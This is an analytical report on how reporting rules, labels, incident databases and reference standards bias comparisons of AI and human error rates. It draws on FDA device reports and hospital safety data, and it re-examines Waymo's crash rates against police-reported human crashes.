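An incident will not be reported if nobody suspects that AI was involved. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. The authorities that receive the reports also have no mandate to combine or publish them. California's law on frontier AI, and a New York law that takes effect in 2027, are narrower still, covering only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. As of May 2026, the team found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. Separate American orders on crashes of automated vehicles probably do more to increase the share of incidents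 that are recorded, but only in one industry.

None of these laws is meant to compare AI with people. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the aims of Article 73 as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. A one-sided record is adequate for those aims but misleading when used to rank AI against people. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns against this mistake and notes that reporting rules and access to data can create apparent differences in performance that partly reflect how the data were collected.

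### Labels that tie an error to AI

People can count an error against AI only if they know that an AI was involved, which they can learn from a label. The EU now requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August 2026. A reader who finds a false statement in marked text can attribute it to AI. If a person had written the same statement, probably no one would add it to a count of human errors.

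Labels can also lead people to overcount AI errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of medical devices that use AI. A Reuters investigation, reprinted in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 that concerned devices on the list. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may include AI errors that the people filing them failed to recognise, but many devices on the list are large machines with parts that can break. Listed devices have been recalled for low battery life, a faulty locking mechanism and, in the case of a scanner, noise loud enough to damage hearing. Counting all 1,401 reports as AI errors would include faults of this kind.

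Reuters also looked at the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about the system in its first three years or so on the market. The maker added AI in 2021, and by November 2025 the FDA had received at least 100 more, including reports of at least ten injuries. That is roughly nine times as many per year. Two patients who had strokes are suing and blame the AI. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links it to the injuries.

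The ninefold rise may have occurred because the AI made the device worse, because surgeons performed more operations with it, or because staff became more willing to report problems with a device they knew contained AI. The reports do not include the number of operations. Without that number and some measure of reporting habits, we cannot tell how much the true error rate changed.

### Public databases of AI incidents

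Several public databases, including the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and a monitor run by the OECD, collect AI incidents, mostly from the news. No comparable database collects news about ordinary human mistakes in recruitment, tutoring or customer service. False information given to a customer may end up in a permanent public list if it came from a chatbot, but almost certainly won't if it came from an employee.

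The databases still miss many AI harms, because a harm is recorded only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and makes it public, and a journalist or volunteer takes an interest. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the databases hold only a fraction of AI harms, and that they over-represent dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents from the three databases that involved children, likewise concluded that they under-count dependency, subtle persuasion and other harms that build up slowly. Every account it analysed came from a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, rather than from a child.

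Fame also affects how completely AI errors are recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which does not file with the regulator, was linked to more incidents than any company that does, except Alphabet, Google's parent. Its total may reflect how many people use ChatGPT and how many reporters write about it as much as how often it errs.

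Trends in reported AI incidents are no easier to interpret than totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that public interest in AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. It says under-reporting is probably much the larger effect, but measures neither.

Recorded counts can change abruptly. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and twelve for 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. Six of the twelve were individual cases and three were safety tests, so nearly all of the total must come from the other three, which summarised wider reports. One of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A single company disclosure can therefore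 add more cases to the count than all the individual cases journalists have found, and a reader who saw only the yearly totals could mistake it for a sharp rise in harm.

### Human answers as the reference standard

Many tests of AI use a person's answer as the reference standard, so they score every disagreement as an AI error, even when the person was wrong. Rebecca Jones, who directs data science at Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, says the state agency has received several reports from health care facilities of fractures that a radiologist missed on first reading and an AI system then found (Betsy Lehman Center interview, *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*). A test that took the radiologist's first reading as correct would score each of these discoveries as a false alarm by the AI.

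Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person errs in 5% of cases and the AI in 2%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

recorded AI error rate = 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%

This is the earlier formula for a recorded rate, with a capture rate of 95% and a false-report rate of 5%. The AI's recorded error rate is more than three times its true one, and 72% of the errors scored against the AI were made by the person. The person's recorded error rate is zero, because the test cannot mark the reference answer wrong. Even a perfect AI would have a recorded error rate of 5%, so no AI could appear better than the person.

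The record instead understates the AI's errors if the AI and the person make the same mistakes, as can happen when developers train the system on human answers. If the AI repeated all of the person's mistakes and made no others, its true error rate would be 5%, but its recorded rate would be zero.

Human mistakes have also been recorded as device problems in real-world use. In January 2019 a patient's HeartFlow Analysis, a software-based heart test, came back negative. Severe chest pain and a further scan later showed that the result was wrong, and the patient needed urgent treatment. The event was reported to the FDA as an injury associated with the device, but HeartFlow's investigation found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and attributes many other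 reports coded as algorithmic malfunctions to errors by technicians or analysts. In one, the user of a glucose monitor had inserted an expired cartridge of test strips.

### AI errors that count as human ones

When an AI contributes to an incident and the report does not mention it, the incident is usually counted as a human error. This lowers the AI's recorded error rate and raises the human one.

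AI's role in an error can easily go unrecorded, as Pennsylvania's reporting system shows. The Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) asks staff to type "artificial intelligence" or "AI" into the description of an event and to name the software, because its analysts may otherwise miss AI's involvement. The agency received more than 300,000 reports in 2024. It has identified very few that describe AI as a cause, but warns that the true number could be higher. Staff may use a device without knowing it contains AI, or may not realise that its design contributed to the event.

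Other health care organisations have the same difficulty. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes a speaker named Economou, who said that there was still no standard way to detect when AI had contributed to a safety event, and that many of the new kinds of error "are difficult to see using our current reporting mechanisms". ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, has extended its national reporting network to AI errors to fill the gap. In its survey of 124 safety and compliance leaders, described in AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*, nearly a third had come across AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9%, about eleven people, reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of leaders, not of AI outputs, so they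 don't give an error rate, but they do show that some organisations know of errors that a statewide database could easily miss.

Workers can cause the same misattribution deliberately by using AI without telling anyone. In a hypothetical company, staff complete 8,000 tasks unaided and make 160 errors, while an approved AI tool completes 1,000 tasks with 20 errors. Staff secretly use other AI tools for another 1,000 tasks, with less checking, and these contain 60 errors. The AI tools' true error rate is 80 in 2,000, or 4%, twice the unaided rate of 2%. But the company records the secret AI work as human work, so its records show 20 errors in 1,000 tasks for AI (2%) and 220 in 9,000 for people (2.4%). AI therefore appears more accurate than people, even though the company finds every error.

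The reversal assumes that undisclosed AI use is more error-prone than approved use. If undisclosed use had the same 2% error rate as everything else, the records would correctly show 2% for both AI and human work. To learn which case applies, the company would need to know how much of its "human" work involved AI, and staff who fear punishment may not say.

### Reports on AI medical devices

Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again to the FDA, which puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE. Errors by AI devices therefore have a formal reporting channel that most human errors lack, but MAUDE contains few reports about these devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) looked up 691 AI devices in MAUDE and found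 reports for 36 of them (5.2%), covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) searched both MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no entry for 826 of 903 devices (91%).

A device may have an empty record because it is safe, because few hospitals use it, or because its failures go unreported. Recalls help to distinguish the last explanation from the other two, because a recall usually means that something was wrong. Ren and colleagues found that 22 of the 43 recalled devices in their data had no entry in either source. In the other study, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no adverse-event report, though the samples overlap, so this adds only modest support. Manufacturers also recall devices for faults they find themselves, or for labelling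 and paperwork problems, so some recalled devices may never have had an incident to report. Still, so many recalled devices had no reports that it is unsafe to treat an empty record as proof of safety.

Many of the reports that do exist lack basic facts. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices and found that 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The event's date was missing from 32%, compared with 22%, and its location was missing from every AI report. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. The researchers note that the makers of these products may be more diligent about reporting, so they do not conclude that the products are bad. A remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but both concerned emergency alerts that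 failed to reach the right people.

The recorded severity is no more reliable. Babic and colleagues found two reports classed as deaths. Both people had used the glucose monitor, but neither description included a claim that the device was at fault. Reports like these add false entries to a database that probably also misses many real errors, so the total can't be read as a minimum count of AI errors.

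Unlike the hospital studies of human error, none of these studies began with a fresh search for errors. They reveal large gaps in the record but not the share of errors that was recorded, so they cannot show that this share is lower than the 35–51% of patient harm that American hospitals captured. *From model failure to system harm* proposes reports that would make such comparisons easier by including the software version, what the AI produced, how the user responded and, where possible, how often people used the system.

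### Errors that someone corrects or nobody notices

Pennsylvania's reports more often describe AI finding a problem than causing one. Jones attributes part of this pattern to how clinicians think about AI. A clinician who sees that an AI recommendation is unsuitable may ignore it and carry on, and many may regard this as an expected part of working with AI. But when AI finds a fracture that a radiologist missed, the radiologist's error is a recognisable event that somebody may report.

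If the AI and the radiologist each miss five fractures that the other finds, and staff report only the radiologist's misses, the record will contain five human errors and no AI errors, even though both performed equally well. This can happen even in Pennsylvania, which requires reports of events that did no harm. Such events make up 96% of the state's total. In a state that collected only reports of harmful events, corrected AI errors would be even less likely to be recorded. Transcripts of coding sessions can preserve faulty AI suggestions that programmers rejected, but someone still has to count them.

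An error that nobody corrects may also go unnoticed. AI systems write fluently even when they are wrong, and an omission leaves nothing on the page to arouse suspicion. People who rely too heavily on AI output may check it less. The Patient Safety Authority notes that a clinician may follow a wrong recommendation and discover the error only much later. By then it may be hard to trace the error to the software, particularly if the provider has deleted the log.

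Some AI errors can't be seen in any individual case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The error appears only when someone compares all the predictions with the outcomes, so a system that records individual events can't capture it, even if staff report conscientiously.

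Human judgement can be miscalibrated in the same way, and a doctor who overestimates risk in 100 patients will seldom prompt an incident report either. But software usually stores its predictions as numbers, so a hospital that also has the outcomes can check their calibration in an afternoon, though until it does, neither the software's errors nor the doctor's are recorded.

A hospital can also abandon a poor tool without telling anyone. In another hypothetical case from Babic and colleagues, emergency doctors find an AI triage tool unhelpful and stop looking at it. Neither the doctors nor the manufacturer have any reason to report a malfunction, so the regulator's database looks the same as it would if the tool worked well.

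### Records that only the operator can see

An operator may know about errors that outsiders cannot count. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, and that outsiders cannot analyse reports that developers keep internal. If a company records 95% of its AI's errors and publishes one in twenty of those, just under 5% of the errors appear in public data. The company's staff and an outside researcher would therefore draw very different conclusions from their records of the same events.

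*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines why companies withhold such records, based on interviews with twelve employees of self-driving car companies who worked with data on crashes and near-crashes. The employees saw this data as a competitive advantage, partly because it contains knowledge about how the company improves its models. The data also takes a lot of work to prepare, and sharing it was contentious even within a company. Companies therefore disclosed little beyond the legal minimum. Twelve interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that better tools for sharing data would not be enough to make companies share more.

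Official disclosure can be incomplete too. The FDA redacts trade secrets from device reports and sometimes receives several reports of one incident, so outsiders may struggle to identify duplicates. Lin, Guo and colleagues observe that the operator often has both the fullest information on exposure and failures and an interest in the result. Operators' analyses can still be useful, and some comparisons are impossible without their data. Outsiders need to know what an operator counted and left out before they can rely on its analysis.

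Organisations also withhold human errors. American hospitals, for example, did not disclose most of the harm events that they were required to report to the authorities. Withholding errors makes the AI look better in a comparison only if AI operators withhold a larger share of known errors than the organisations that employ the human staff.

### Which side the record is likely to favour

The table shows whether AI or human errors are more likely to be recorded in each setting. The side whose errors are recorded more completely will look worse than it should. Only the first row is based on a measurement of how many human errors are recorded in the same activity, and no row is based on such a measurement for AI errors.

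| Setting | Side probably captured better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes of robotaxis and private cars in the US | AI | Until 2025 fleets had to report even minor bumps, and about half of all human crashes go unreported |
| A test that treats one person's answers as correct | AI, with human errors added to its total | The test cannot record an error by the person; Betsy Lehman Center describes fractures that AI found after a radiologist missed them |
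| High-risk AI in the EU once the logging duties apply | AI, if someone reviews the logs | The law requires logs for AI but not for people who do the same work by hand |
| Newsworthy failures in customer service or tutoring | AI | Public databases collect AI incidents and have no human counterpart |
| Slow harms, such as dependency on a chatbot or on a person | Unclear, and both rates are probably low | *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* finds that incident databases under-count such harms; nobody has measured the human side |
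| Hospital incidents in which AI played a part | Human | Patient Safety Authority relies on staff to recognise AI and name it in the description |
| Scans that both a radiologist and an AI read | Human | Reports describe AI catching human misses, while clinicians may override bad AI advice without reporting it |
| AI medical devices and the clinicians who use them | Unclear | Ren and colleagues found no reports or notices for about half of recalled devices, but Babic and colleagues found human errors filed as device faults |
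| Office work with undisclosed AI use | Human | Reasoning only: errors in secret AI work count as human ones |

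## What happens to self-driving crash rates when the records are aligned?

Crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars are recorded under very different rules from those involving human drivers. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 7.4 reported incidents per million miles, nearly twice the rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same cities. When researchers kept only the Waymo incidents that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police, Waymo's rate fell to 1.28, less than a third of the human rate. Other ways of aligning the records also favour Waymo, though by different margins.

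### What companies and police officers record

The record of automated crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, which applies to about a hundred named companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving. A robotaxi company must report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Until June 2025, this requirement covered any physical contact that caused or allegedly caused damage, however slight. Companies must act on any notice they receive, including complaints and news stories, without waiting to verify it. Under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, far more than a private driver risks by not reporting a minor crash.

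A robotaxi company is also unlikely to miss a crash, because the car's sensors record it. Privately owned cars with partial automation, whose drivers must stay attentive, often lack this recording equipment. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes than one without it because it learns of more of them. Surveillance bias can therefore distort comparisons between car makers as well as comparisons with human drivers.

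The June 2025 amendment raised the threshold for minor crashes. Robotaxi companies must still report every crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They must report other crashes only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if there is any damage and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. For example, a company may now leave out minor damage caused by a delivery van backing into a stationary robotaxi, but must still report such damage if the robotaxi backs into the van.

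This exempts a common type of incident. In the older reports that IIHS analysed, the automated car was stationary in 58% of incidents and was the striking vehicle in only 9%. Counts from before and after June 2025 are therefore not comparable, and Waymo (2025) mentions the change in the notes to its crash data. The share of reported crashes in which a robotaxi hit something will probably rise, even if the cars drive as before.

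NHTSA did not design the order to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early warning of safety defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. After a consultation in 2026, NHTSA kept the order unchanged and declined to make companies report their mileage.

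Crashes by human drivers enter the data mainly through police reports. Someone has to call the police, and an officer has to decide that the crash merits a report. The damage threshold for a report is $300 in Arizona, $1,000 in California and Texas, and $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 53% of American crashes have no police report. The share is 60% for crashes that only damage property, 32% for those that injure someone, and zero for fatal ones. Among injured people, the unreported share falls from 34% for minor injuries to 6% for serious ones, and to zero for anything worse.

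These estimates are uncertain because the figure for damage-only crashes relies on reporting rates from an earlier study, which drew on insurance records and a survey about crashes in 2010. Telephone surveys alone suggest that fewer crashes go unreported. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* put the unreported share of all crashes at about 30% in 2010, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 1981. The insurance data showed many more damage claims than the survey did, and Blincoe and colleagues considered the insurance data more accurate because they came from actual records. The true number of crashes is 1.4 times the police count if 30% go unreported, and 2.1 times if 53% do.

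### The Insurance Institute study

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to make the company reports resemble police reports. Their study for IIHS covers Level 4 vehicles, whose automation needs no human supervision under certain conditions. They collected every report that companies filed on these vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024.

The 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents, because companies often filed updates and two companies sometimes had to report the same crash, as General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise did. Counting records instead of incidents would have overstated the total by 73%. The researchers then removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also removed two incidents whose descriptions were too incomplete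 to judge, which left 736.

For each of these, the researchers read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on its sides. This test accounts for both the reporting threshold and the capture rate. A crash that did $1,500 of damage should not count if most drivers would have settled it privately, because the police data would be missing similar crashes between human drivers. A deployed airbag always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene generally did not.

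The researchers accepted any answer on which two of the three agreed, and discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. They counted every "maybe" as a "yes", which works against the automated cars, and so treated 22% of the incidents as reportable. More severe crashes were more likely to count as reportable. The share was 7% for backing crashes and 72% for crashes in which one vehicle hit the side of another at a right angle. All six incidents with serious injuries counted.

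Only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Its driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, based on police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas and years. The human figure excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars did not yet drive without a person at the wheel. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

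### How the ranking reverses

The tables in Teoh and colleagues' study contain the figures needed to compare Waymo's unfiltered count with the human rate, though the study does not make this comparison. Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved a Waymo car with no driver. Over 49.957 million miles, that is 7.4 per million, or 1.8 times the human rate. Counting only the 64 reportable crashes lowers Waymo's rate to 1.28 per million. The other 308 incidents were real, but similar bumps between human drivers are mostly absent from the police data. If the researchers' coding is right, unequal recording had multiplied the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate by 5.8.

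The reversal would hold even if the researchers had misjudged some incidents. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 incidents, or 45%. Counting only the 25 definite cases would lower Waymo's rate to 0.50.

The results by city show that police records also differ from each other. The last column is a calculation from the study's injury figures.

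| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 75% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 78% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | no Waymo injury crashes |
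| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 81% lower |

Waymo's advantage looks much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that this may reflect inconsistencies in what people report to the police, and the injury figures support that explanation. About 53% of San Francisco's police-reported crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. It seems more likely that fewer minor crashes reach the police data in San Francisco than that drivers there have fewer of them. Arizona's low $300 reporting threshold probably widens the gap by bringing more minor crashes into the Phoenix data. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is almost the same in all three cities, although Waymo had only 14 injury crashes in total.

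### Other ways to align the records

Researchers can also align the records by adding missing crashes to the human record instead of removing minor incidents from the automated one. Waymo does this for injury crashes on its public safety data hub, using the 32% underreporting estimate from Blincoe and colleagues. Up to December 2025, its cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.90. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.65, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower.

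For minor crashes, the correction can decide which side looks better. If 30% of human crashes go unreported, the human rate in the IIHS study rises from 4.06 to 5.8 per million miles, still below Waymo's unfiltered 7.4. If the share is 55%, Blincoe and colleagues' estimate for vehicles rather than crashes, the human rate rises to 9.1, above Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues also note a problem with the method, which assumes that the unreported crashes people mention in surveys resemble the minor contacts that companies report. In 43% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Many drivers would not remember such slight contact when surveyed, and some might not have noticed it.

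The choice of roads can affect the human benchmark more than the correction for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 7.47 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27. Without the correction, Waymo's benchmark would still be about 5.1, four times the IIHS figure. Waymo uses data from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland. But in Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks.

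A comparison also needs the same unit on both sides. A crash between two private cars involves two human drivers, whereas a robotaxi fleet usually supplies only one of the vehicles in a crash. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate corresponds to the second figure. Electrek compared Tesla's robotaxis with a human rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which is close to the first. If that rate counts crashes rather than vehicles, the robotaxis crashed about five and a half times as often as human drivers, not nine times. With Electrek's allowance for unreported crashes, the factor would fall from a little under four to about two.

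Another remedy is to compare only severe outcomes, which people seldom leave unreported. Up to December 2025, Waymo's cars had 83% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo counts a crash in the second group only if the police recorded a serious or fatal injury, so the same standard applies to its cars and to human drivers. It does not correct either benchmark for unreported human crashes. Some human airbag crashes probably do go unreported, so the 83% figure may slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

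Even in the 170.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by the end of 2025, there were only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 38 expected from the human benchmark. The company's latest figures cover more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. It also states that at least 841 people avoided injury, based on the estimated number of injury crashes prevented and an assumption of one injured person per crash.

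Insurance claims can capture crashes that nobody reported to the police. In the survey about crashes in 2010, people had reported 79% of damaged vehicles in injury-free crashes to an insurer and 64% to the police. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?*, used liability claims to compare Waymo with human-driven cars over Waymo's first 25.3 million miles. Teoh and colleagues consider the results consistent with their own. But if people claim more readily against a large company than against a private driver, Waymo's rate is inflated. Insurers' data are also hard for outsiders to obtain, and the reinsurer Swiss Re did this study with Waymo.

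The most complete human record comes from vehicles fitted with instruments. *Establishing a crash rate benchmark using large-scale naturalistic human ridehail data* (Flannagan, Leslie and colleagues, 2023), a University of Michigan study that Cruise commissioned, found 64.9 crashes per million miles among human ride-hail drivers. That is sixteen times the police-reported rate in the IIHS study and nearly nine times Waymo's unfiltered rate of 7.4. The comparison with Waymo is valid only if both counts start at the same severity. Ride-hail drivers also stop at busy kerbs more than most people do, so their crash rate may not represent other drivers. Waymo also notes that there are no public data on ride-hail drivers' crashes and mileage for checking such a benchmark.

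The table compares these results. Its percentages use unrounded rates where available. The injury and airbag rows run to December 2025, and Waymo's figures in the other rows end in 2024.

| Comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless incidents, against police reports | 7.4 | 4.06 | 183% |
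| Incidents a reasonable person would report, against police reports | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% |
| Injury crashes, with unreported human crashes added | 0.71 | 3.90 | 18% |
| Crashes in which any airbag opened | 0.28 | 1.63 | 17% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | 8% |
| All driverless incidents, against instrumented ride-hail cars | 7.4 | 64.9 | 11% |

Waymo does worse only in the first row, which is also the only comparison made without trying to align the records. But nearly all the other rows use Waymo's mileage and incident reports, so an error in either would affect several rows at once.

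### How far to trust the result

The IIHS study acknowledges that its coding is subjective. The researchers worked from descriptions written by the companies, nearly all of which contained redactions. The study describes no blinding, and the researchers could hardly have mistaken the incidents for human crashes. They also did not apply the same judgement to human crashes, but accepted the police data as it stood. A stronger test would mix descriptions of human and automated crashes, remove the clues to which was which, and have people who did not know the source judge them all. Two of the study's authors had also written the RAVE checklist, a guide to such comparisons, with Waymo researchers.

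To check their coding, the researchers looked at whether company reports mentioned police involvement, such as an investigation at the scene. Reports did so for 68% of the "yes" incidents, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 16% of the "no" ones. The researchers conclude that the coding was consistent and, if anything, overstated how often people would call the police. The conclusion about consistency is sound, but the one about overstatement is doubtful because the "no" group is so large. Across all 736 incidents, these percentages imply about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 that the researchers counted as reportable.

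If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of the 372 incidents. That would give a rate of 1.65 per million miles, or 41% of the human rate instead of 32%. This rate may still be too high, because police involvement does not always lead to a crash report, and a robotaxi may attract an officer's attention when an ordinary car would not.

The types of crash are further evidence that lenient coding does not explain the result. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Equally lenient coding of all crashes should have reduced both rates by similar proportions, whereas a real difference in driving would mostly affect the crashes that a car can avoid by braking in time. However, there were only two crashes of the first kind and 13 of the second, and the 40% difference could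 be due to chance.

Waymo supplies its own mileage, but only a very large error in it would change the ranking. Its 64 reportable crashes would match the human rate if its cars had driven 15.8 million miles, less than a third of what it reports. The human mileage is also uncertain. The federal estimate for Phoenix fell by 18% between 2023 and 2024 while the number of crashes hardly changed, which raised the human crash rate there from 4.56 to 5.55. The researchers suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, and found that the drop made no substantial difference to the overall result.

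Empty cars affect the injury figures more than the crash total. In 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could be hurt. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone on board. If the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars, Waymo's injury rate would be about 0.58 per million miles, even counting every crash of unknown severity as an injury crash. That is 61% below the human rate, instead of 81%. Travelling empty makes each mile safer, but it isn't evidence of driving skill, and extra traffic from empty robotaxis could cancel out the benefit.

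The roads also differed. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers'. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell how much of the difference in crash rates comes from the roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly caution that the cars in Waymo's data travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it shows how Waymo compares with people as they actually drive, not with a careful, sober driver.

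Some results in the study rest on very few crashes. Waymo's higher rate in Austin comes from two crashes in about half a million miles. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes and has a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's cars could have been much safer around cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous. Waymo's own later data are more favourable. By the end of 2025, its cars had driven 10.7 million miles in Austin, with an injury crash rate 80% below the benchmark. Across all its cities, they had been in seven crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 46 expected from the benchmark.

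None of this shows that automated cars in general are safer than people. Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation before it stopped in October 2023, but its crash rate can't be calculated without its mileage. The researchers considered 35% of Cruise's incidents reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. This could mean that Cruise's crashes were more serious, or that it reported fewer minor ones. It would also be hard for researchers to keep repeating this analysis for each company. NHTSA now expects about 5,400 automated-vehicle crashes to be reportable each year, and Teoh and colleagues say that reading individual descriptions is unsustainable.

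Another objection is that human drivers are very reliable when judged by fatal crashes, which have the best records. Police data contain essentially every fatal crash, so underreporting cannot make human drivers look safer than they are. In the four cities, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one in its 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. The fatal San Francisco pile-up of January 2025 happened just after the study period ended.

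The objection is weaker for serious injuries. Police reports miss only about 6% of people with such injuries, and Waymo's advantage is larger for these injuries than for crashes in general. At the human rate, 270 million miles of driving would result in about six fatal crashes, enough for a rough comparison. But Waymo's headline results combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show how its cars compare with human drivers on deaths alone.

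## Does AI-written code fail more often, or is it traced better?

Studies disagree about whether AI-written code has more faults than human code, and none of the large ones measures how often either kind fails in use. In open-source projects, developers undo changes by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code less often than human changes, but undo those by another agent, OpenHands, more often. Security scanners find more weaknesses in AI code than in human code in Python and Java, but fewer serious ones in C. The records also make the comparison harder, because researchers have to trace each fault to a particular change and work out whether AI wrote it.

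### Tracing a fault to its author

Most software projects keep their code in a version-control system such as Git, which stores the project's history as a series of *commits*. A commit is a saved set of changes with an author, a time and a short message. If a commit breaks something, a developer can *revert* it by creating a new commit that undoes the original and usually identifies it. This makes reverts easy to attribute. But developers sometimes revert sound work because plans have changed, and they fix many bugs with a new change instead of a revert.

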